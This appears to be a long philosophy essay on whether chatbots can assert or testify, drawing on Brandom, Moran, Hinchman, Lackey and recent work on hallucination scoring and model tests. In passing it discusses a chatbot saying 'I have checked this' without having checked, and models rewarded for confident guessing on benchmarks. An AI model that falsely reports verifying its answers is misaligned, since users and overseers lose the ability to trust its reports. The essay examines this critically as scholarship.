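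Systems have changed since philosophers first had this debate, so the conditions should be reconsidered one at a time. The public can now follow a model's credibility more easily than a fitter's, because outside testers publish how often particular models are right. It is harder to know what that record applies to. A fitter's reputation follows him from job to job, but a company can replace the model behind a familiar product name overnight, and the same model may do well when it searches a manual and badly when it does not. A named version of a model still meets the condition, which requires only that people be able to keep track of its credibility.

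Sensitivity to credibility is less clear. Butlin and Viebahn allow that some chatbots may have it, since human judgements of their answers shape them in training. But when a developer retrains a model on its errors, the change resembles a firm sending its fitter on a course, or even replacing him with a better one. The fitter may not have noticed any loss of credibility. An assistant that keeps notes between conversations comes closer to the human case. If a user catches it inventing a part number, it can record this and check the next number against the catalogue before replying to her. It then adjusts to her distrust in later conversations with her, which the thermometer that counts button presses cannot do.

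The condition about interests is the hardest to meet. When a model gets a bad reputation, its developer is harmed because it loses customers. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that for a bad reputation to harm the model itself, the model would probably have to be conscious or care about some feature of itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that either is true of the systems they discuss. Pursuing a goal over many steps, as AI agents do, does not settle whether an agent has interests. A purchasing agent that suppliers no longer believe will fail to buy a pump, so its loss of credibility gets in the way of its goal. But a thermostat also works towards a set room temperature, and nobody thinks an open window is bad for the thermostat. Even with more memory and longer tasks, an agent might care about its goal or might only behave in ways that tend to reach it.

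However, the condition itself is open to doubt. Williams and Bayne point out that there is no robust sense in which losing credibility is bad for a small child, and they treat a mixed result on the three conditions as a sign of proto-assertion. They also note that, besides lacking interests, the thermometer cannot defend or explain a reading, or switch from reporting to storytelling. They think the intuition that it asserts nothing would be weaker if it could do all of this. This is a good reply, because an example can show that interests are necessary only if nothing else is missing from it. A dying man who tells his family where he buried the money also casts doubt on the condition, since he has no reputation left to protect but has certainly told them something. Butlin and Viebahn could plausibly answer that he still cares about being believed, but then caring matters more than any penalty.

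Sanctions can also depend on a person's position. *Denotation Without Answerability*, by the blogger anotherpanacea, discusses a lawyer named Lee whose brief cited a nonexistent case, *Matter of Bourguignon*. Lee had a duty to retrieve and read the opinion, and she could lose her right to practise for failing to. A language model has no such position to lose. An institution could create a register of approved models and remove the careless ones, but unless a model cared about its place, removal would protect the public without punishing the model.

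### Commitments, scorekeeping and a parrot

Brandom describes conversation as a game in which each player keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to and what they have a right to claim. A person who says that a thing is made of copper has also committed herself to its conducting electricity. If she goes on to say that it is made of aluminium, the others can hold the contradiction against her. On Brandom's view, knowing what "copper" means is largely a matter of knowing which further claims the word commits you to and which it rules out.

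Claims commit people to actions too. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces, "The house is on fire." She doesn't grab her favourite toy and run, or know that she should, so she hasn't understood what she said. Schlangen (2025), a computational linguist who draws on Brandom, argues that something is a commitment only if breaking it can have social consequences, though these may be as mild as someone's annoyance.

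Brandom's best-known example here is a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If it never makes a mistake, a listener with her eyes shut can infer that something red is nearby, much as she could from a light sensor. For Brandom, though, the parrot is at most a measuring instrument, "labelling, not describing" the things it responds to. It does not take the thing to be coloured, or deny that it is green. When a person says "That is red", her hearers can use what she said as a premise in their own reasoning, but when the parrot squawks the same words, they can reason only from the fact that it squawked.

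Unlike the parrot, a chatbot that says something is red will usually also say that it is coloured and not green, and a user can keep track of its claims over a long conversation. Two Australian philosophers, Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady, argue that tracing such connections is not enough for a chatbot to count as making assertions.

### The testimony gap

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) start from what AI ethics calls the "responsibility gap". If a machine does harm, the machine cannot bear moral responsibility, and it may be unfair to blame people who could neither predict nor control what it did. To this they add Brandom's claim that asserting something is an act that makes whoever performs it responsible for justifying the assertion. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that if machines cannot be responsible for what they do, they cannot be responsible for what they "say"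 either, and so cannot testify. A "testimony gap" exists wherever a machine's output seems to tell people something and nobody is responsible for the claim.

They have their own explanation of why machines cannot be responsible. To hold someone responsible, we must be able to make sense of the idea that they feel remorse and deserve punishment. We tell remorse from irritation by people's faces, voices and bodies, and they ask what it would mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse. They admit that this explanation is controversial, but their argument would work just as well with any other reason for thinking that machines cannot be responsible.

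Sparrow and Flenady say that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a person vouches for them, which means taking responsibility for their truth even though she did not produce them. They think people rarely notice this because somebody has nearly always vouched for a machine already. A nurse who reads a blood-pressure monitor, for example, relies not only on the device but also on the people who made it, tested it and bought it for the hospital.

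That last claim is too strong, as Brandom's parrot shows. Sparrow and Flenady accept that a reliable squawk is good evidence of something red. They also accept that a person can watch a machine over time, conclude that its outputs track the facts, and form beliefs on that basis, though she is then responsible for doing so. So an output that nobody has vouched for can still be evidence, but the reader can't pass a challenge on to anyone. If the woman in the cellar tells her neighbour that his pump can safely run dry for two minutes, and he asks how she knows, she has to answer for the figure herself.

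A more basic difficulty is the step from moral responsibility to answerability. A nine-year-old who says that the shop is shut can give her reasons, take the claim back, and find that her brother doesn't believe her next time, though nobody treats her as a full moral agent. Sparrow and Flenady point out that people feel shame at missing something obvious, and that professional bodies punish gross errors of judgement. This shows that we judge human speakers morally, but not that only moral agents can owe reasons. A machine might give reasons and withdraw claims without being open to blame.

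Sparrow and Flenady could reply that a child who gives reasons also minds being wrong, and that this is why her reasons count as hers. Their argument would then rest on much the same ground as Butlin and Viebahn's, that nothing matters to the machine. They also say that ChatGPT lacks the practical side of a concept such as "red", since it cannot stop at a red light. This was a fair point about a program that only produced text, but it is a weak one about an AI agent that reports a part out of stock and then cancels the order, or about a driverless car, although nobody can blame the car for failing to stop.

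### Can you vouch for what you cannot check?

If people have to vouch for what a machine writes, they need grounds for doing so, and often they cannot verify a particular output. Sparrow and Flenady answer that the person vouching need not understand how the machine works. It may be enough that someone whose judgement her peers respect has watched it over time and found it reliable.

An engineer checks 300 running limits that a model gave for pumps against test results and finds them all correct. If the model were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So she has reasonable grounds for saying that the model is wrong less than 1% of the time on questions of this kind. She has no such grounds if the next question concerns an unusual pump, or if the supplier has since changed the model. Even a model that is wrong once in 200 answers will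 probably give her several wrong figures in the next thousand, and she will not know which ones they are.

She can therefore vouch for the model as a source without being able to defend each figure. If a customer challenges one, "I checked 300 like it" is a reason to trust it, whereas "the machine said so" is only an excuse. But her checks don't explain where the two minutes came from, which is what the customer wanted to know. An engineer who vouches for a human colleague can send the customer to that colleague for an explanation. On Sparrow and Flenady's view, an engineer who vouches for a machine has no one else to send the customer to.

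This is part of what they mean when they say that the gap can only be "plastered over". They also mean that a community decides who may vouch for which machines, and that it may later decide it was wrong, as judges revise earlier judges' decisions. In their example, a police force uses a program's outputs to justify arrests in a minority neighbourhood that it has long over-policed. An expert's testimony that the program works does not settle whether anyone should act on its outputs. All of this seems right, but much of it applies to people too, since communities have also had to change their minds about which human experts to believe. So machines differ from other sources because there is no one behind the voucher to question, not because standards of trust remain open to revision.

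*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises a further problem with using human stand-ins to fill the gap. Commitments in speech are directed, meaning one particular speaker owes them to another. If the chatbot told the woman her pump would be safe, a company's general assurance that its product is accurate is not obviously a commitment to her about her pump. People may also simply decide that someone is responsible for a machine's claims, which could be unfair if that person never agreed to vouch for them and had no way of checking them.

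### Following a norm without being answerable to it

A woman who burns each page of her diary may still write down only what she knows, and so follow a norm that nobody will ever be able to hold her to. This suggests that a machine could also follow a norm of assertion without being answerable to anyone for breaking it. Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) treats the question as a research project of taking each proposed norm and asking whether a machine-learning system could follow it. They find the knowledge norm a tempting place to start.

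Following a norm takes more than behaving in line with it. A kettle that switches off when the water boils complies with the instruction not to let it boil dry, but the instruction plays no part in what the kettle does. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for more than such compliance in language models, using a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without people knowing, yet it is absurd to assert. The usual explanation is that by asserting that it is raining, the speaker presents herself as believing it, then denies that she does.

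They gave 200 sentences of this form to twelve models, eleven that anyone can download and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The models had to judge whether a speaker called Robin made sense. Nearly all of them ranked Moore's sentences as people do, below ordinary sentences and above outright contradictions. Rewording the sentences made little difference. But when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a school worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points among models that reasoned before answering, compared with only 6 points for ordinary sentences. So most of the models responded to whether Robin was asserting something, as well as to the words.

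Zheng and colleagues then asked what Robin would say in various situations. In one, she has good evidence for a claim but cannot believe it. For example, she has read an inspection report that says a glass skywalk is safe, but she still expects it to give way. Most of the models predicted that she would say the skywalk was not safe, following her belief over her evidence, which fits a norm of asserting only what one believes. But when asked who might say "It is safe, but I don't believe it", several of the same models picked a speaker in this situation, although they had ruled out that Robin would say it. In their written reasoning, many models named Moore and applied a remembered rule. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

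This is useful evidence of how the models judge others, but weaker evidence of how they speak, because all the questions were about Robin. A system could recite a norm perfectly and still break it in its own answers. Most people follow the norms of assertion without being able to state them, and Williams and Bayne suggest that an implicit grasp of the norms may be enough. Testing whether a model follows a norm itself requires looking at when it makes claims and when it holds back.

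### Paying for errors

Developers can influence this by how they score answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model gets its best score by always guessing. Nine of the ten widely used tests the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

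They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. So the model does best if it answers exactly when its chance of being right, *p*, is above the threshold, *t*.

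With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, which is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.) With *t* = 0.9, it costs 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. The expected scores for answering are then:

| Chance of being right | Expected score, *t* = 0.75 | Expected score, *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| 80% | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.8 | +0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure of the two-minute limit should state it under the lower threshold and say "I don't know" under the higher one. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature* in 2026, calls tests that state their penalties this way "open rubric" evaluations. It recommends open-rubric versions of the tests developers already use.

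The rule works as intended only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues report that the two often match after a model learns to predict text, but that further training can disturb this. A model that is 95% sure but right only half the time will answer when it should not and lose points, and developers can use the score to correct it. But the nine-point penalty has the same limitation as the button on the thermometer. It changes what the system does, but nothing in the rule makes losing points bad for the system.

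A model could follow the scoring rule perfectly and still violate the knowledge norm. Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and one winner. The draw is over but the result is still secret, and a ticket holder asks a model whether her ticket has lost. The chance that "Yes, it has lost" is correct is 0.999999. With *t* = 0.9, the expected score for saying so is 0.999999 − 0.000001 × 9, or 0.99999. Under the scoring rule the model should give this answer, but by Williamson's standard it should not.

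Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough lottery can pass any threshold short of certainty. At *t* = 0.99999, a wrong answer loses 99,999 points, but the expected score for telling a ticket holder that they have lost is still about 0.9. If all million ticket holders ask, the model scores best by telling each of them that they have lost, although one of these statements must be false. With *t* = 0.9, it would finish with 999,999 − 9 = 999,990 points.

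Definitions of knowledge that rely on confidence have the same problem. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) includes one by which a model believes any claim to which it assigns high confidence relative to the alternatives, and knows any such claim that is true. By that definition, the model knew that the losing tickets had lost, which Williamson denies. More refined accounts can also give strange results. *Knowledge from Probability* (2021) considers a lottery in which Alice holds 999 tickets and each of a million other people holds 1,000. It discusses a principle which implies that an onlooker can know that Alice will lose, if she will in fact lose, and acknowledges that this seems odd.

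Mandelkern and Dorst could take the lottery as one more reason to give up the knowledge norm. A developer doesn't have to take sides, because the model can give a better answer than either "yes" or "I don't know". It can say that the chance of winning was one in a million and that it has not seen the result. It knows both things, or at least has as good a claim to know them as to know anything. The scoring rule rewards the flat "yes" only because the test asks for a flat answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that there are other ways to express uncertainty but note that some sound unnatural, such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

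### Asserting only with a certificate

The lottery answer lacks a basis that the ticket holder could inspect, such as a published winning number. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes requiring such a basis when an AI system's answer could affect someone's health, liberty, legal status or part in public debate. Under his proposal, the system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that others can inspect and contest. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined" and give a reason. A certificate might consist of the cited records together with a computation that an auditor can check.

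Jülich takes the idea from L. E. J. Brouwer, the Dutch mathematician who founded intuitionism. For Brouwer, a mathematician may assert a statement only once she has a construction that proves it, and may deny it only once she has shown that it leads to a contradiction. Until then she may do neither, however likely the statement seems. Jülich likewise lets a confidence score form part of a certificate but never replace one. A certificate can lapse if new records undermine the old ones.

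He argues that "Undetermined" must be an available answer. A system that answered "yes" or "no" to every question in its field, always with a sound certificate, would be a method for settling every question in that field. Where no such method exists, a system that always answers "yes" or "no" must sometimes do so without a certificate. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, by contrast, a tester can make a model abstain less often just by lowering *t*.

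Jülich's rule and Williamson's agree on the lottery. Before the announcement the system would return "Undetermined", and afterwards it could cite the winning number. The rules differ when the records are good but wrong. A system that cites a misprinted manual may have a certificate that meets the agreed standard and still assert something false. Jülich accepts this, because in his scheme "Asserted" means that the support meets a declared standard, whether or not the claim is true. His rule is therefore closer to a norm of justified assertion, with the added demand that the justification be open to the public. Many useful answers would become "Undetermined" under this rule, which is presumably why he limits it to high-stakes cases.

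Unlike the chatbot's fluent explanations, a certificate would let the woman in the cellar find out where the two-minute figure came from. If she read the test report herself, she would hardly need to take anyone's word for the figure. Most users will not read the report, and will rely on the fact that somebody could. If she did read it and found that the test was on a different pump, she could make a precise objection, but the certificate alone would not oblige anyone to reply.

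## Does testimony need a speaker who gives their word?

When a fitter tells the woman in the cellar that the running limit is two minutes, he gives her his word. Someone who files a test report doesn't, even though the report can show her where the limit came from. On the assurance view, the fitter's word gives her a reason to believe him that evidence of his accuracy could not. If the assurance view is right, a chatbot's answer lacks something important unless somebody gives their word through it.

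### The photograph and the drawing

In 1957 Paul Grice imagined two ways of letting a Mr X know that another man has been too familiar with Mrs X. You could show Mr X a photograph of them or draw him a picture. The photograph would give him a reason to believe this even if he had found it on the floor, but the drawing gives him a reason only if he sees that you are trying to tell him something.

In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran argues that a speaker gives the listener a reason to believe a claim by openly taking responsibility for its truth. The speaker's wish to be believed does not seem to be a reason by itself.

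Moran supports this with an argument about planted evidence. A detective who finds a cigarette butt in an ashtray may infer that a certain man was in the room. If she learns that somebody left it there to make her think so, she will normally stop relying on it. Hearers always know that a speaker chose his words to influence what they believe, yet they don't normally discount the words for that reason. He concludes that a telling does not work as evidence. If it did, we would do better to watch people when they are off guard, or ideally to read their minds.

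Graham (2020), in *Critical Review of Richard Moran’s The Exchange of Words*, replies that planted evidence is suspect only when somebody planted it to mislead. He imagines a theist who believes that God produced all the evidence for the laws of nature so that people could read his thoughts. The theist has no reason to think less of the evidence. This seems right, and the piles of stones that hikers leave to mark a path are a more ordinary example. Graham adds that asking a person is the only way to find out many of their beliefs.

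So the argument from planted evidence fails, but Moran's contrast still holds. If you see Graham get up from the sofa and head for the fridge, you have evidence that there is beer in it. But if there is none, you can complain to him only if he told you there was.

Moran stresses that the speaker must take on this responsibility freely. A man who names his accomplice in his sleep may give the police excellent evidence, perhaps better than anything he would say awake, but he has not given them his word. On Graham's reading of Moran, the hearer can reason that the speaker would not have freely given her a right to complain unless he had good grounds for what he said. This reasoning is sensible, but it looks a lot like drawing a conclusion from evidence.

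### An invitation to trust

Kant described a man who packs his suitcase in front of you when he has no plan to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he deceives you by giving you evidence, but does not invite you to understand what he is doing. Hinchman (2005) argues in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* that telling adds an invitation.

Suppose you look as if you need to know the time, and a woman tells you it is noon. You treat her remark as if you had merely overheard it, and don't think it gives you any reason to believe it is noon. Hinchman says she would be entitled to feel slighted, because she invited you to trust her and you refused. She would have no such complaint if you had just seen her bang her watch against a lamp post, because you would then be doubting the watch.

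The speaker takes on a burden too, because telling someone something gives them a special right to make the speaker justify it. In Hinchman's example, Stephen tries to avoid this burden. He thinks Anna was cruel to her mother during a visit to her parents, but he knows that telling her so will start a row. So on the way home he muses aloud that her mother looked sad and that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. Anna may come to believe it if she thinks he is a good judge of such things. But he has not told her, so she does not have the special right to make him justify it.

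A speaker can also withdraw the invitation openly. Hinchman imagines someone who says that the Liar Paradox is older than his companion thinks, then adds "don't take my word for it" and names an ancient book where she can look it up. He still asserts this, but on Hinchman's account he has withdrawn the telling. A referee for the journal disagreed and thought that naming the book strengthened the telling. On either view, the speaker has encouraged his companion to base her belief on the book.

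The right to demand reasons also helps the listener when a third person asks for them. In *Assurance views of testimony*, Nickel imagines that his friend Frost tells him that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. When Macy asks how Nickel knows, he can say that Frost told him, without having to search the catalogue. Macy can then take her doubts to Frost, who may have to pass them on to whoever told him. Benjamin McMyler argues that only the assurance view can explain this, because if Frost's words were just evidence, Nickel would have been responsible for weighing them and would also be responsible for defending his conclusion.

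### Trust and reliance

Someone who believed Frost and then learned that he had made it up would probably feel betrayed. Annette Baier made this reaction central to the philosophy of trust in her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust". For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, which leaves you open to harm if they have none. Kant took his walks so regularly that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits without trusting him to keep to them.

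Later philosophers doubted that trust should be defined by goodwill. Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill but does not trust her. He proposed that trusting someone means relying on them in a way that makes you ready to feel betrayed if they fail you. Katherine Hawley argued in 2014 that you trust someone to do something when you believe they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to meet that commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and you rely on her leftovers, you have no grounds for feeling betrayed when she eats it all herself, because she never made a commitment to feed you.

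Someone can betray you even when everything turns out well. Hinchman, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, describes someone who does what you trusted her to do, but only because somebody forced her. A fitter who invents a running limit for a customer's pump and happens to be right treats her similarly. The pump survives, but she would have reason to resent him if she found out.

Some notions of trust are less demanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, trust in testimony involves at least some optimism that the speaker knows what she says or is telling the truth. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, go further and say that someone trusts a chatbot when they are willing to accept its output as a help in gaining knowledge. They worry about people who trust chatbots more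 than the chatbots' accuracy warrants. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it would also apply to Kant's neighbours, who relied on his regular walks to tell the time.

The assurance view needs the richer kind of trust. Hinchman says that if you have good evidence of a speaker's reliability, you don't need to trust her, because you can treat her as a "truth-gauge". When you take her word, your belief rests on your trust in her, much as your belief that you had cereal for breakfast rests on trust in your memory. You don't have to collect evidence that your memory works before relying on it, but it must in fact work. Likewise, the speaker must be trustworthy, and there must be no evidence against her that you ought to have.

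### The eavesdropper

Schmitt's *The Assurance View of Testimony* sets out Lackey's best-known objection in full. Ben and Kate think they are alone in the office. Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair with the new intern, and he is right and has impeccable grounds. Their colleague Earl, who knows as much about Ben's reliability as Kate does, is eavesdropping and comes to believe it too. Intuitively, Earl's reason for believing it is as good as Kate's, although Ben has not assured him of anything.

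One reply is that Kate and Earl are in different positions, because Ben can feel slighted if Kate doesn't believe him, and she can resent it if he turns out to be untrustworthy. Lackey answers that much the same is true of Earl. Schmitt thinks that Kate does have a special right to complain, because Ben offered her his word, but he agrees with Lackey that this doesn't give her a better reason than Earl has to think that the boss is having an affair.

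Moran replies differently. He accepts that Earl gets a reason too, but says Earl gets it only because Ben gave his word to someone. If you overhear a man say "The rain in Spain falls mainly on the plain", you can't tell whether his knowledge of Spanish weather matters until you know whether he is reporting the weather or practising his vowels. Graham explains the idea with speed limits. Only the police can fine a speeding driver, but every driver who knows about the fines can expect most others not to speed by much. In the same way, Earl can expect Ben to have grounds because Kate could hold Ben to account.

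This is the more convincing reply, but it creates a problem for Moran. Earl predicts that Ben will be careful because carelessness could get him into trouble, and that prediction is based on evidence. Kate could reason the same way. Schmitt also doubts that anyone has to give their word at all. Suppose you overhear someone answer a question and believe the answer, then learn that it was part of an oral exam. The student was not assuring the examiner of anything, but you would hardly conclude that you never had a reason to believe the answer.

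Unlike Earl, Kate has the standing to call on Ben for his reasons. Krista Lawlor thinks that eavesdroppers have this standing too. Nickel cites a study by John Turri in which people did not usually grant it to them, but suggests that this may be because of privacy, since it is awkward to make someone defend a remark you were not supposed to hear.

### When the speaker is unreliable

The other main objection is that giving one's word does not make a claim true. In 2011 an investigation found that Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean, had based much of his research on fraudulent data. Colleagues and doctoral students who took no part in the fraud had believed what he told them. He was highly trained, journals had vetted his work, and he had a reputation to lose. Nickel thinks defenders of the assurance view seem committed to endorsing the trust that Stapel's colleagues placed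 in him. He would prefer an account on which testimony in science calls for substantial independent checks, even though this gives assurance a smaller role.

Schmitt argues that accepting someone's assurance gives you only a practical reason to trust them. Accepting a dinner invitation gives you a reason to go, but a credible threat to hurt you for going gives you a better reason to stay home. A threat could outweigh an accepted invitation to trust in the same way. But a threat has no bearing on whether the speaker's statement is true, so it cannot weaken the kind of reason that supports a belief.

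A speaker's offer to take the consequences of being wrong doesn't by itself help the hearer tell whether a claim is true, either. Schmitt compares it to an offer to toss a coin. You agree to believe a claim if the coin lands heads and its denial if it lands tails, and I agree to take the consequences if you end up believing something false. My offer might make a mistake less harmful to you, but you would be no closer to knowing whether the claim was true.

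Moran and Hinchman have a reply, because neither holds that an assurance is enough. Moran holds that a speaker's assurance gives the hearer a reason of some kind, but whether it is a good one depends on whether the speaker is sincere and has checked the claim as he should. Hinchman requires the speaker to be trustworthy in fact, so Stapel's colleagues gained no entitlement from him, however reasonable their trust seemed to them. This answers the Stapel case, but it relies mostly on the speaker's reliability, so it is fair to ask what the assurance adds.

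Nickel finds one answer in Hinchman's later writing. In an example, Henrik wants to know whether some leftovers are safe to eat, and a device that reads Serena's brain waves correctly shows that she believes they are. Her belief may not be enough for him, because he has just had food poisoning and his standards are higher than hers. But if Serena assures him that they are safe, she takes responsibility for meeting his standards as well as her own. Speakers who know they may have to answer for a claim also tend to take more care over it, which makes them more reliable.

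Both benefits are real, but a hearer could get either without an assurance. A chatbot can adjust its answer if Henrik mentions the food poisoning, and developers can make a system more careful by changing its training. So the case that an assurance gives the hearer a special kind of reason to believe is weak. There is a much stronger case that it gives the hearer a claim on the speaker, and neither Lackey nor Schmitt has undermined it.

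### "I have checked this"

Suppose the woman in the cellar asks the chatbot whether it is sure about the two minutes, and it replies, "Yes, I have checked this." If a fitter said this, he would be giving her a full assurance. He would be inviting her to stop looking into it, and she would have reason to be angry if he had not checked.

In principle, it is fairly easy to check whether the chatbot's sentence is true. Some systems can search for a manual and open it, and a log would record whether this one did. The sentence alone does not prove much, as Amanda Guinzburg's exchange with ChatGPT about her essays showed.

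It is harder to find anyone who gave an assurance. The chatbot can produce an answer or withhold one, so it has something like the choice that Moran cares about. But a speaker who gives an assurance must also be able to take on an obligation. Sparrow and Flenady think no machine can do this, which is why they describe a testimony gap. The developer can take on obligations, but nobody there has spoken to her about her pump. Developers also commonly display a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes and that users should check important answers, which is much like saying "don't take my word for it".

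The speakers might instead be the people who wrote the training text, since some of them presumably gave their word about pumps to readers of a forum or a manual. At best, the woman is eavesdropping on them. She is worse off than Earl, who knows that Ben said these words to Kate, because the model may have produced a sentence that none of those writers wrote.

She may still feel that something has told her about her pump. Heersmink and colleagues borrow the philosopher Don Ihde's term "quasi-other" for a machine that people experience as more than an object but less than a person or an animal. They point out that chatbots say "I" and answer follow-up questions, and that ChatGPT's replies appeared word by word, as if someone were typing.

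On Hinchman's account, feeling addressed is not enough to entitle you to believe what you think you were told. If someone says "Pass me a spoon" and you hear "It's noon", you may reasonably think she told you the time, but you have gained no entitlement to believe it, because she hasn't given you her word about it. The woman with the pump makes a similar mistake if nobody has given her their word.

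She may not be at fault, though. Hinchman also imagines a man who puts up party invitations meant only for people on his block, in a place where strangers see them too. He could reasonably say that he never invited the strangers, but he would have to take responsibility for leading them to think he had. A company that designs its product to say "I have checked this" is in much the same position. It may not have assured anyone that the figure is right, but it should take responsibility for making people think somebody had.

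The chatbot's remark can still be evidence. Suppose the chatbot is right about 80% of questions like hers. If it adds "I have checked this" to nine in ten of its right answers and to nine in ten of its wrong ones, the remark makes no difference, and the chance that the answer is right stays at 80%. If it adds the remark to nine in ten right answers but only three in ten wrong ones, the chance rises to

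(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.72 / 0.78, or about 92%.

A fitter's fear of being caught helps keep the remark truthful, but a chatbot's developer has to rely on training or on having the software produce the remark only after a search. The woman usually can't tell how well either method has worked.

### Does the practice make it testimony?

One could object that this pays too little attention to how people use chatbots. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, points out that people ask chatbots questions, believe the answers, push back when they seem wrong, accept corrections and get annoyed when a chatbot is evasive, whereas nobody treats a thermometer this way. Miranda Fricker, following Edward Craig, distinguishes an informant, whom we engage with as a speaker, from a mere source of information. Petruzella uses this distinction to argue that people already treat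 chatbots as informants in ordinary conversation.

He criticises what he sees as a double standard. People accept a chatbot's statements about history or law as testimony but dismiss whatever it says about its inner states, where taking it seriously might create moral obligations. He also considers the objection that people only talk as if chatbots were testifying. He replies that either the practice is genuinely testimonial and brings commitments with it, or it is an elaborate pretence and we should ask why we keep it up.

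A third possibility is that someone questions a chatbot to get more evidence. If the chatbot drops the two-minute limit as soon as she expresses doubt, she has learned that the figure was shaky. If it gives the same figure ten times and cites the same page of a manual, she has learned that its answer is consistent and which page to check. She can do this without pretending or supposing that anyone has given her their word.

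Petruzella's argument also places the obligations on the wrong party for the assurance view. He says that they are procedural, and that hearers must evaluate a chatbot's claims fairly. Even if he is right, this is an obligation on the woman, whereas the assurance view requires someone to have an obligation to her. A village could ask a statue for advice and scold it every day without placing the statue under any obligation. Scolding a chatbot, unlike scolding a statue, changes its next reply, but this does not make the chatbot answerable for what it has already said.

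Freiman and Miller pair their "quasi-testimony" with "quasi-trust", an attitude to machines that resembles trust in a person. The term fits the woman, who expects more from the chatbot than Kant's neighbours expected from his walks and may well scold it over her ruined seal. But if Hawley is right that trust involves believing in a commitment, and nobody made one, then nobody has betrayed her. She can reproach the company for encouraging her to expect too much, but she would have a different complaint against a fitter who gave her his word.

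If the assurance view is right, people can learn from a chatbot's text only as they learn from other evidence. This may be good enough in most cases, and a chatbot with a strong record on pumps is a better guide to them than a sincere but ignorant neighbour. But when somebody asks for reasons, no speaker is obliged to give them. If Nickel had heard about Shakespeare's diaries from a chatbot instead of from Frost, he could not have referred Macy's doubts to anyone obliged to settle them.

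## Is a reliable source enough?

The woman in the cellar may not mind that nobody has vouched for the running limit, as long as her pump isn't damaged. She wants the right limit, and a source that almost always gives it seems good enough. Reliabilists think justification requires little more than that kind of reliability.

Reliabilism is the dominant theory in analytic epistemology today. Elizabeth Fricker writes in *Unreliable Testimony* that it would not be without Alvin Goldman, who published his first articles on it in the 1970s. On Goldman's account, a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer can't say why it works. Eyesight in good light is such a process, unlike wishful thinking. With testimony, the process includes how the hearer decides whom to believe. If someone believes whatever strangers tell him, his process is unreliable,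 even when one of them happens to be an expert.

Vallor and Wu (2020) argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that people in general already take a reliabilist attitude to machine learning without saying so. People use systems whose workings nobody can explain to them, presumably because the systems keep getting things right.

### Words or beliefs?

On the usual view of testimony, a speaker's words matter because they express what she believes. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words* contrasts this "belief view" with Jennifer Lackey's "statement view", on which hearers learn by understanding and accepting the words themselves. Her best-known supporting example is Stella, a creationist teacher who tells her class that humans evolved. The children seem to come to know this, but Stella doesn't know it, because she doesn't believe it.

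Lackey also describes a stranger case, in which surgery has left a woman called Bertha with two faults that cancel out. When Bertha sees a deer, she thinks it is a horse, but she lies and says it is a deer. When she sees a giraffe, she thinks it is an elephant but says it is a giraffe. Her eyesight and honesty are both unreliable, yet her statements about animals are almost always true. Lackey concludes that a speaker must be reliable in what she says, whatever she believes. Stella is the more persuasive example because there is a good explanation for her accuracy. She has read the right books and thinks it is her job to teach what is in them.

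In his review of Lackey's *Learning from Words*, Zimmerman (2008) accepts that Stella's pupils learn from her but doubts that what a speaker says matters more than what she believes. If the pupils found out why Stella rejects evolution, some might start to doubt it too, which suggests that they had assumed she believed it. He adds that people who say what they don't believe are far more often liars and flatterers than conscientious teachers, so hearers are right to care about sincerity.

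This advice is good for judging people, since what a person believes is usually the best clue to whether her statements are true, but it is less useful with a chatbot. If the chatbot has no beliefs, sincerity can't make its answers accurate, so the reader needs some other clue.

### Can you learn what your source doesn't know?

If Stella's pupils can learn from her even though she doesn't believe what she says, people may also be able to learn from a source that believes nothing. Wheeler (2020), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, argues that at least some robots can testify, and that this classification matters because how we treat sources of knowledge often has social and legal consequences. Christopher Green had earlier defended a similar view, arguing that a belief taken from a machine can have the same content and standing as one taken from a person, and that the hearer uses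 the same abilities to form it.

Lackey herself does not take this step. She writes that "testimonial beliefs are acquired from persons", who have intentions, desires and motives that other sources lack. But this claim restricts what she calls testimony, and Stella's case does not show that a hearer can learn only from persons.

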